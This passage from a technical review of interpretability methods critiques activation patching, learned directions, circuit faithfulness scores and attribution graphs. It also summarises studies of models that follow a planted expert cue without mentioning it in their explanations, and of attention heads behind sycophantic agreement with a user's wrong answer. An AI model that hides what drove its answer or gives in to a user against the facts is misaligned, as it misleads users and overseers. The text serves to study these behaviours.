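We could also describe the MLP result by saying that the activation has two active directions that cancel, like the opposing heads in the previous section. In the two-number example, the sum direction raises the output by 1 and the difference direction lowers it by 1. Makelov and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, but consider it unlikely, mainly because the effect hardly depends on what the MLP has learned. When they replaced its weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. They expect to find such directions in nearly every MLP between two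 components that exchange information, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs contained exactly cancelling mechanisms.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later components ignore, so a good direction can also have a disconnected part. Their example is a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used to explain their idea. The network turns an input $x$ into the activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals $x$. The third number carries the signal, and patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But when Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the third number's direction, the output rose only to 1.8, so the test would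 wrongly reject the direction that carries the signal.

This objection depends on the remaining part being shorter than 1, which weakens the patch. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1 and say this makes the problem worse, but with rescaling the patch gives an output of exactly 5, so the test accepts the third number. It also accepts the illusory direction, because a network with one output has only one direction that matters, and whatever remains of any vector points along it. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works. GPT-2 Small's MLP has 768 outputs, so the test can tell directions apart there.

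Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the evidence are stronger. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also warn against relying on the logit difference, which can fall a long way without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a signal, so one component can matter even if it doesn't flip answers on its own. In a second experiment, on recalling facts, each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. As Wu and colleagues say, such a direction may only make the model return one particular answer.

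The two groups mostly agree about GPT-2 Small. Wu and colleagues repeated the training and also found the name's position in the residual stream (about 70% of answers flipped) and hardly any of it in the MLP (4%). They disagree about what a strong effect of this kind would mean. Wu and colleagues would regard it as interesting evidence of hidden causal structure, while Makelov and colleagues would not count it as part of how the model does the task. Both can be right, because such an effect shows what the model can do when someone alters its activations, while the usual claim is about how it behaves without intervention.

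### How training inflates an effect

A learned direction can also exaggerate an effect that is real. In the table above, the learned residual stream direction lowers the logit difference by more than copying the entire residual stream does, although the whole contains the part. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why this happens. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the activations on the two prompts and $w$ the gradient of the output, which describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation. Approximately, the effects of the two patches are

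$$\text{direction } d: \;(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta), \qquad \text{whole state}: \; w \cdot \Delta$$

The effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole state, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the others have a combined effect in the opposite direction. If $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, the whole state has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. If $w = (0, 1)$ instead, the whole state has no effect but the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5, which is the illusion from the two-number example.

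More generally, when $\Delta$ and $w$ are at an angle $\theta$, the largest effect that any direction can have, relative to the whole state, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the last state before the output. At that angle, intervening along $d$ can have up to 3.3 times the effect of intervening on the whole state. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective for DAS, keeps falling as the probability of the target answer rises, so training pushes $d$ towards this maximum.

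They tested this in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Copying the entire last state before the output has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt, so the correct effect size is known. The effect of DAS was larger than this in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, with a median of 1.64 to 3.00 times the correct size, depending on the model. When they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the prompt, its effect was typically within 3% of the correct size.

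Earlier in the network, DAS is compared with *whole-state patching*, which copies the entire residual stream vector at one position and layer, because this method involves no training. In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no detectable positive effect, alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the prompt.

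Tanyel and Ayvaz froze attention to find out how the extra effect reached the output. A patch can change the information that later heads copy from the patched position, or how much attention they pay to that position. Freezing keeps every later attention weight at its unpatched value, so the patch can change only the information copied. With attention frozen, whole-state patching kept 90% of its total effect, but the excess of DAS over whole-state patching shrank by 58%.

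In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to judge the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." At the verb in layer 10, whole-state patching moved the answer 9% as far as replacing the prompt did, while the learned direction moved it 86% as far. With attention frozen, the learned direction's effect also fell to 9%, so it had worked mainly by drawing attention to a word that the model otherwise mostly ignores at that stage. This is suspicious because whole-state patching has no comparable effect. Working through attention isn't suspicious in itself, since the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit also work by redirecting attention.

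These results matter for comparisons between methods, because ranking by effect size favours a method trained to produce a large effect, as DAS is. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods for locating concepts, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. A bug in the released code lowered the other methods' scores on 19 of the 29 tasks, which explains part of DAS's lead over them. But DAS also scored higher than whole-state patching on all ten unaffected tasks, at every model size.

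A direction can be right even if its measured effect is inflated. The effect of Makelov and colleagues' residual stream direction is inflated too, but there is other good evidence for that direction. Whole-state patching measures only the net effect at a site, so it would miss two parts whose effects cancel. It can measure the effect that Makelov and Wu disagree about, but, as Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge, it can't settle how to interpret that effect.

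### An effect whichever cue the donor carries

Even whole-state patching can change the output for reasons unrelated to the property under study, because any foreign activation may disturb the model. Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested for this in *What Would Falsify It?*, a study of how models explain their own answers. The prompts were multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations seldom mentioned it. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanation uses the cue anyway.

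Copying activations from the run in which a model answered into the run in which it explained its answer shifted the prediction of the explanation's next word by 0.194. Activations from a run with a different cue shifted it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect was the same regardless of the cue. The 0.194 shift alone is therefore weak evidence that the cue's influence carries over into the explanation.

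Eftekharizadeh therefore proposes to judge such claims by a difference:

$$\text{specificity} = \text{effect}(I_C) - \text{effect}(I_0)$$

Here $I_C$ is the intervention that supposedly acts through the variable $C$. The control $I_0$ uses the same procedure at the same place but lacks the identity of $C$. With prompts of matched length, this difference was −0.0017 for the copied activations (confidence interval −0.041 to 0.022).

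Another test used a direction fitted to predict which option the cue named. Eftekharizadeh either erased the activation's component along this direction or replaced it with its value under a different cue, and measured the effect as a share of the effect of changing the cue itself. One control was a random direction that followed the typical spread of the activations, and the other was fitted the same way as the real direction but with scrambled cue labels. To pass, the real direction needed a clear effect, and the control's effect had to be reliably less than half as large.

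| Claim | Evidence for it | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|
| The cue changes the answer | Named option chosen 64–68 points more often | Survives (comparison with the same questions without the cue) |
| Activations reveal which option the cue named | $R^2$ of 0.94–0.97 | Survives (new questions) |
| A few components carry the cue into the explanation | Top components had 2.4 times the effect of random ones | Fails (1.85 times on other questions, where 2 was required) |
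| Copied activations carry the cue into the explanation | Shift of 0.194 | Fails (0.189 with another cue) |
| The explanation uses the cue direction, Llama-3.2-3B | Erasing it had 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue | Fails (scrambled labels gave 61–76% of this) |
| The explanation uses the cue direction, Llama-3.2-1B | Replacing it had 0.05% of the effect of changing the cue | Passes, but with unequal edits |

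In Llama-3.2-3B, the real direction clearly outperformed the random one, so a researcher who used only that control would have accepted the claim. In the two Qwen3 models, the effects were absent or close to zero. Llama-3.2-1B passed the formal test, but the real edits were about 3 times as large as those with scrambled labels and 12 times as large as the random ones, which could by itself account for the difference in effect.

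The results therefore clearly support only the claims that the cue affects the answer and that researchers can read the cue from the activations. Whether the explanation uses the cue remains open. Eftekharizadeh says that a failed test means "not established" and doesn't show that the cue has no influence. The study also always kept the answer fixed while changing the cue, so a positive result could have reflected whether the cue agreed with the answer rather than which option it named.

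The scrambled control may be stricter than intended. It mixes up the labels but still builds its direction from real differences between prompts with different cues. That direction may therefore partly represent the cue, so erasing it could remove some information about the cue. If so, the control shows that the effect isn't specific to one pair of options, but the effect could still depend on cues.

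### Controls to look for

A random direction is a fair control only if both edits are the same size. The size of an edit depends on how much the activations differ along its direction, so giving both directions the same length isn't enough. By Tanyel and Ayvaz's formula, patching along a random direction in GPT-2 Small's residual stream transmits on average only 1/768 of the effect of patching the whole state, so almost any chosen direction will have a larger effect. Researchers should scale up the random edit to match the chosen one. Even then, the comparison mainly shows that the chosen direction isn't arbitrary. A control direction fitted to scrambled labels also tests whether the fitting procedure alone produces the effect.

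Donor prompts should differ from each other only in the property under study. They should be the same length because a model also encodes each token's position. In an early version of Eftekharizadeh's experiment, removing the cue shifted all the later tokens, and the misalignment produced an apparent effect. A donor prompt that named a nonexistent option gave an effect ten times as large as the real effect. A useful set of donors therefore includes one with the same value of the property, one with a different value, and one of the same length without the property.

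Checking whether a patched activation stays within the natural range is harder. In the two-number example, the patched activation $(0, 1)$ is exactly as long as the normal ones, and its value along the patched direction is the one from prompt A, so both would look normal. The problem is visible only in the second number, so researchers need to compare activations along the directions that later components use. Makelov and colleagues did this for GPT-2 Small's MLP. Along the direction that affects the name movers' attention, the MLP's output barely differed between the two name orders before the patch, but differed strongly afterwards, and the wrong way round. Leaving the natural range isn't always a problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite work by Grant and colleagues that separates harmless departures, which don't affect behaviour, from those that activate hidden pathways.

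The most direct control is to find out which components write to a direction and which ones use it. For the residual stream direction in the IOI task, Makelov and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads write to it. They also computed, without using DAS, the direction that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to. Its cosine similarity with the direction DAS had learned was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

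## Does a circuit that reproduces the output show how the model computes it?

In the IOI study, two quite different sets of heads reproduced GPT-2 Small's output, so a good score didn't show which set described the computation. The test can also change what the components do, because when researchers replace everything outside a circuit, the remaining components receive combinations of inputs that may never occur in a normal run.

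### What goes into a faithfulness score

Miller and colleagues list six choices behind a faithfulness score:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to replace whole components or single connections
- which values to use as replacements
- at which token positions to replace them
- whether to disrupt a normal run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

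They compared seven well-known studies, and no two had made the same choices. How to measure the output is a further choice.

The difference between components and connections matters most here. As in path patching, researchers can replace a component's output for one recipient only. If $C$ is the set of connections in the circuit, and the starting vector counts as a component, component $v$ receives

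$$\text{input}_v = \sum_{u:\,(u,v)\in C} h_u \;+ \sum_{u:\,(u,v)\notin C} \tilde{h}_u$$

where $h_u$ is what component $u$ outputs in this run and $\tilde{h}_u$ is the replacement. Replacing a whole component instead changes the input of every later component.

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing whole heads, which gave the score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues kept only the circuit's own connections, at the token positions it specifies, the median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does. This is awkward because this version of the test matches the original hypothesis most closely. Scores were lower when they ablated every token position, or when they replaced heads with activations from another prompt instead of averages.

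The score also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.3. Averaging first gives $3.3/4.1 = 80\%$, while averaging the two percentages gives $(75\% + 300\%)/2 = 188\%$. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues looked at individual prompts and found a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero. But the middle half of the scores also covered a wide range, so the circuit matches GPT-2 Small on average but not on many individual prompts.

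Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, report scores even further from a match. They studied how Pythia-70M continues ambiguous openings such as "After the politician signed the bill". A comma next means the politician signed the bill, while "was" means the bill begins a new clause. For sentences of this kind, they selected 65 sparse autoencoder features, which scored 3.48 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For another kind, 155 features scored 0.20. They conclude that important features are missing and don't claim to have found the full mechanism, but they still analyse the most influential features. This is reasonable, since a feature can affect the output even if the list is incomplete.

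Scores vary partly because the tests measure different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because other researchers compiled it from a program. At each position, it outputs the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every prompt of the same length. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. Three search algorithms had seemed to miss parts of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined it by the same kind of ablation that the algorithms used.

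In IOI, likewise, a circuit tested with zero ablation must also work out that a name should come next, while mean ablation supplies that information. A percentage reported without the ablation method therefore doesn't specify what the circuit reproduces.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Scores that change with the method could still be useful if they ranked circuits in the right order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They used two measures, each on 100 prompts. The faithfulness score $F$ measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's:

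$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y p_M(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_M(y \mid x)}{p_S(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $p_M$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to each output $y$. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two agree exactly. The second measure, $Q$, is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model on new prompts. Geng and colleagues call the circuit with the higher $Q$ the better one, $B$, and the other the worse one, $W$. The score *misranks* the pair if

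$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

Some of the circuits were published ones with between one component and 75% of the components swapped for others from outside the circuit. These edited circuits show how the score behaves without any search algorithm. The rest came from four automatic methods. ACDC tests connections one at a time and removes each one if doing so barely changes the output, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table shows the share of misranked pairs for three kinds of replacement in $F$. The rows for automatic methods combine all four tasks.

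| Circuits compared | Resampled | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Edited, Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Edited, Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Edited, Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| Found by EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

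In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 Small has to complete a year so that it is later than one mentioned earlier. Here $Q$ is the share of completions that are later, whether or not they match the model's. With zero ablation, choosing between two circuits by the score was no better than choosing at random, which would misrank about half of the pairs. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score gave a later year 26 percentage points less often, on average, than the other circuit.

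The misranking rates for resampling look worse than they are, because most of the errors were small. In the misranked pairs from automatic methods, the circuit that resampling preferred had a $Q$ only 0.9 to 2.0 points lower on average. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 test prompts with three different replacements, so on a task with one answer per prompt, 1 point is 3 out of 300 runs. Many of these pairs may be in the wrong order by chance. Among the edited circuits, resampling misranked 2,879 pairs, but the loss was 5 points or more in only 333 of them, less than 1% of all pairs. With zero ablation, the loss was that large in 10,607 pairs, or about 21%.

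The score can disagree with $Q$ without being wrong. Suppose the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, a KL divergence of 0.002, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1, a divergence of 0.47. The first circuit is much closer to the model, but $Q$ ranks the second higher because it gives the same answer as the model. Switching to another score doesn't remove the disagreements. For circuits from the automatic methods under resampling, the logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs and the difference in probability misranked 17.6%.

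A larger problem is that Geng and colleagues always measure $Q$ under an intervention, resample ablation, so a high misranking rate for zero ablation partly reflects differences between the two kinds of ablation. They point out that a circuit can match the model's answers on this test without containing the model's mechanism. The published circuit for Docstring, a task about completing the description of a Python function, has a $Q$ of only 34%, so either the circuit is seriously incomplete or the test disrupts it.

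Better evidence against zero ablation comes from ten small models that other researchers had trained to contain a known circuit. In one of them, the known circuit agreed with the full model 99.9% of the time. Zero ablation still gave an edited circuit a higher score than the known one in 72% of comparisons, even though those edited circuits agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average. With resampling, an edited circuit scored higher in 1% of comparisons.

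Geng and colleagues attribute such errors to *context distortion*, meaning that replacing signals outside the circuit changes the inputs of the components inside it. A circuit can then score well because the replacements happen to affect it little. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that the score had misranked on both sets of prompts and whose circuits differed in $Q$ by at least 0.5 points. Without changing the circuits, they restored the original signals on some of the connections outside them. For 96 pairs, they found a set of restored signals that made the score rank the better circuit first, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. For 60 pairs, they needed to restore only about 5% of the groups of connections, typically the inputs to a single component.

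This shows that the replaced signals influence the ranking, even when they come from real prompts, but it's weaker evidence that the ranking becomes more accurate. The researchers tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, looking for a reversal. It would help to know how often the same search overturns a correct ranking. They also acknowledge that restored signals may supply information that the circuit doesn't compute. If most of the surrounding signals come from the intact model, the score measures how well the circuit works as part of the whole model rather than whether it can do the task alone.

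### Several circuits for one behaviour

A perfect score under a perfect test still wouldn't single out one circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. Their main example computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute it from simpler logic gates, such as

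$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B)$$

$$(A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A)$$

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons. The researchers removed parts in every combination and found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. They then labelled each neuron in these circuits with any logic gate that fitted its activations, which gave an average of 536 complete interpretations per circuit. They also started with two algorithms and, by swapping activations between inputs, tested which groups of neurons behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

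The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. It fell when the researchers trained one network to compute up to four functions at once, presumably because each part of the network then had more to do.

These counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. For instance, adding a useless neuron to a working circuit makes another working circuit. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from some noise, so there is little behaviour that could rule out a wrong interpretation. Méloux and colleagues did, however, find 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that large language models may be different, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears there.

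Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the same problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five unrelated words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five words again, and the model had to copy the target as the next word. The researchers used four bands of prompts, grouped by how common their words were in the models' training data, and a mixed control condition. They ran ACDC three times for each, which produced 15 circuits per model.

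The circuits for rare and common words differed, and those for rare words were larger in every model but the smallest. But repeated runs on words from the same frequency band gave circuits that differed nearly as much, so the differences don't show that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. The table shows the overlap between two circuits, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. It also shows how much accuracy improved, in percentage points, when the researchers added connections found for one band to a *core*, the connections found in all five conditions.

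| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on the same band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The added connections helped on other bands almost as much as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe them as connections found for only one band. But in every model, adding them closed the entire gap between the core and complete circuits on their own band, so they may have included everything outside the core. If so, this test is weaker than it looks, because connections found for three or four bands would probably help on the others.

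Another result doesn't have this problem. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit, so the connections unique to one band were unnecessary. Only 1–2% of these appeared in all three runs for that band, compared with 57–82% of the core. ACDC seems to have selected most of them arbitrarily from redundant routes.

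The researchers also swapped the residual stream at the last word between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time. This result is less informative about the mechanism because the swap worked only at later layers, where the activation may already contain the word to be copied. If so, the remaining layers would produce that word however the model had found it.

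To check that their methods could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised list, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components, and the methods detected the difference. The methods are therefore unlikely to have missed two entirely separate mechanisms for rare and common words, though smaller differences remain possible. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower bands were 92% accurate on the two higher ones, but circuits from the higher bands were only 72% accurate on the lower ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for rare words being larger.

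Their results also depend on testing individual connections rather than whole components. A common shortcut is to keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the core's accuracy from about 12% to about 97% because it restored many connections that ACDC had removed.

The study therefore addresses only part of the problem that Méloux and colleagues raised. It shows that different lists of connections can be incomplete samples of the same redundant mechanism, so the result of a single search shouldn't count as the circuit for a task. Keeping the connections that recur across several searches is better, and raised accuracy by about 5 points. But the researchers didn't test whether several algorithms could fit these shared connections equally well. These connections involve a large proportion of the heads known to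 copy repeated sequences, which supports one familiar interpretation without excluding others. Whether an explanation has to be unique is a separate question.

### Different circuits for different prompts

Circuits can also differ because the model really does handle some prompts differently. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace a separate circuit for each prompt, without replacing activations from other prompts. Their method, ACC++, asks why an attention head attends to a particular token. Before the softmax, and leaving aside the scaling, the attention score from position $d$ to position $s$ is

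$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s, \qquad \Omega = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual stream vectors and $\Omega$ combines the head's query and key weights. The sum is the singular value decomposition of $\Omega$, which splits it into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$. Since $x_d$ is itself a sum of earlier outputs $o_i$, the score becomes

$$\sum_i \sum_k \sigma_k\,(o_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

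Each term is one earlier component's contribution through one direction. Franco and colleagues call this contribution a *signal*. They estimate how much each signal raises the attention weight and remove the strongest ones until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals form the connections into that head. They do the same for $x_s$, then repeat the process for the attention heads that produced the signals.

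On the IOI task, the circuits for GPT-2 Small fell into two clear groups according to whether the correct name came first or second. The wording of the sentence made little difference, whereas the circuits in Pythia-160M grouped mainly by wording. Both groups in GPT-2 Small used the same name mover head, but other components sent it quite different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the name mover attended to that mark. When the correct name came first, this cue did not help, and the name mover relied on more general signs of parallel structure.

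A list of heads would not show this difference, since the same head appears in both groups. The result also fits Miller and colleagues' finding that the published IOI circuit scores higher on prompts where the correct name comes second. A circuit averaged over both orders may not describe either order accurately.

The descriptions of the signals are tentative. A language model wrote them from examples of text in which each signal was strong, and another check tested whether they fit such text better than random text. The descriptions passed for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Signals are also selected for their effect on attention, not on the answer. Franco and colleagues found that removing signals often affected performance on IOI, but this doesn't establish that each circuit is complete.

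Bayat Makou and colleagues object that Franco and colleagues never tested whether a circuit from one group of prompts works on the other, so the circuits might differ in structure but do the same thing, as those for rare and common words did. But the circuits for GPT-2 Small split cleanly by name order, whereas the circuits for different frequency bands differed barely more than those from repeated runs. Unlike ACDC, ACC++ also doesn't choose between redundant routes by deleting connections in sequence from the whole model. The evidence for two mechanisms is therefore better than it was for word frequency, but a transfer test would make it much stronger.

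### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs also describe one prompt at a time, but they trace the computation in a substitute for the original model. Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network that takes in the residual stream at each layer, turns it into sparse features, and uses these to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. The *replacement model* uses these predictions in place of the real MLP outputs. The features are easier to interpret than neurons, so a graph of their connections is easier to read.

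The replacement is far from exact. In an 18-layer model, the most likely next token under the largest replacement model matched the original's on about half of a varied set of prompts. To explain a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term at each layer,

$$e_\ell = y_\ell - \hat{y}_\ell$$

where $y_\ell$ is the real MLP output on that prompt and $\hat{y}_\ell$ is the transcoder's prediction. They also fix the attention weights and the normalisation at the values they had in the original run. With these corrections, the replacement produces exactly the original output on that prompt, and the direct effect of each feature on later ones is linear, so the researchers can calculate it.

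This exact match would hold for any set of features, however bad, because the error terms $e_\ell$ are defined to make up the difference. It is therefore not evidence that the features are right. To judge the features, we need to know how much of the output comes through them and how much comes through the error terms, which the graph leaves unexplained.

Even if a transcoder's errors are small, its features might not work as the MLPs do. The Anthropic researchers warn that a transcoder could learn a different mechanism that gives the same outputs on its training data, a problem they call mechanistic faithfulness. Suppose an MLP adds numbers by a general rule, but one sum appears very often in the training text. The transcoder might devote a feature to that sum alone. The graph for that sum would then wrongly suggest that the model had memorised the answer. Franco and colleagues say that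 researchers have found learned features of this general kind to be unstable and not uniquely determined.

The researchers can check a graph by changing its features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. Because the original MLPs respond to the change, this test can show that a mechanism exists only in the replacement model. But it has the usual problems of steering, and a correct prediction supports only the part of the graph that was tested.

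An attribution graph also can't explain why a head attended to one word and not another, because it treats the attention weights as fixed. In the IOI task, that is most of what needs explaining. ACC++ traces the signals that direct attention, but unlike an attribution graph, it doesn't trace what caused an MLP to produce one of those signals.

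## Does a mechanism found on short test prompts still work in chat?

Most of the experiments so far scored one token at the end of a short prompt. People mostly use language models in conversations, which differ from these prompts in four ways. Developers have trained the model further on examples of good replies (*instruction tuning*), which changes its weights. A *chat template* adds special tokens that mark where each turn begins and who is speaking. The text is usually longer. The model also writes a whole reply instead of choosing between two words. GPT-2 Small already handles the IOI task differently depending on which name comes first, so these larger changes could easily affect whether a mechanism still works.

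| Change | How it could weaken an effect |
|---|---|
| New weights | Later components may respond less to the same signal, or the signal may lie along another direction |
| Template tokens | The last token is now a marker instead of a word from the question, so an edit at that position changes something else. The template can also move a behaviour to a ceiling or floor |
| Longer context | Attention spreads over more tokens, so less of the signal may arrive |
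| Free generation | A different first word can still lead to the same answer, and later words can correct it |

The effect of a longer context can be large. Suppose an attention head gives one relevant token a score of 5 and $n$ other tokens a score of 0. The weight on the relevant token is then

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + n}$$

which is 0.88 with 20 other tokens and 0.13 with 1,000. A trained model may avoid this by giving the relevant token a higher score, so the loss isn't inevitable.

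### The same model with and without its template

Researchers can test the effect of the chat template alone by keeping the weights fixed and running the same prompts with and without it. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding the template lowered accuracy on maths problems in all six models, with 200 questions per model and otherwise identical prompts. This shows that the template can change behaviour, but not whether any mechanism stopped working.

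A limited search found no study in which an intervention works on plain text but fails when researchers add the chat template, though one may well exist. Without such a study, there is no direct evidence that the template alone breaks a mechanism.

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested one intervention with and without the chat template, and the effect persisted. The study asked eight small instruction-tuned models and their base versions about themselves, with prompts such as "Describe what is happening computationally as you generate this response." A language model judged whether each reply contained a disclaimer ("I'm just an AI") or a claim of experience ("I feel").

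| Condition | Replies with a disclaimer | Replies that claim experience |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Tuned model, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Tuned model, chat template | 53% | 1% |

In every model, the template raised the rate of disclaimers and lowered the rate of experiential claims. In three of the models, Maczan computed a steering direction for disclaimers at a middle layer by taking the usual difference between average activations. The next table shows the share of replies with a disclaimer.

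| Model | Plain text | Plain text, direction added | Template | Template, direction added | Template, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 70% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 65% |

Adding the direction raised the rate by an average of 22 percentage points on plain text and 21 points with the template. The effects are also similar in log-odds, so the direction works about as well with the template even after allowing for the different starting rates. On plain text, steering raised the rate to about the level the template alone produces, or higher.

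Maczan concludes that the direction is closely related to the mechanism by which the template increases disclaimers. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the effect persists. Any direction that promotes disclaimers could match the template's disclaimer rate if applied at the right strength. The template also nearly eliminates experiential claims, but subtracting the disclaimer direction mostly left those claims unchanged, so the direction reproduces at most part of the template's effect. A better test would measure how far the template moves the activations along this direction, then undo only that movement.

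The steering result has other weaknesses. A random direction of the same length lowered Qwen's disclaimer rate by 25 points, and Maczan couldn't explain why. Only a narrow range of steering strengths was useful. With the template on, the disclaimer rate across the three models was 54% without steering, 55% at strength 1 and 77% at strength 2, but at strength 3 about 15% of the replies were broken. Finally, Maczan found the direction in chat and applied it to plain text. Researchers who find a mechanism on plain text need it to work in chat, and this study didn't test that.

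### Base and instruction-tuned models

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, compared attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning. They used multiple-choice science questions that the model answered correctly until the user named a wrong option. To find the heads responsible, they patched each head's output at the last token from the prompt without the opinion into the prompt with it. They measured how much of the shift towards the wrong answer this reversed:

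$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit difference between the right answer and the user's. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the original logit difference completely.

In the tuned model, the important heads in the first 17 of 32 layers carry the user's opinion, and those in the later layers retrieve the answer. Chen and colleagues separated the two groups with another prompt, which contained no opinion but swapped the letters of the right answer and a wrong one. The late heads mattered for both the opinion and the swap, while the early heads mattered mainly for the opinion. On questions where the model had always given in to the user, patching just four early heads cut the sycophancy rate to 13.5%.

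Both groups already exist in the base model.

| | Early heads | Late heads |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten heads shared by both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between their effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of tuned effects on base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, base and tuned | 0.051 and 0.116 | About 0.12 in both |

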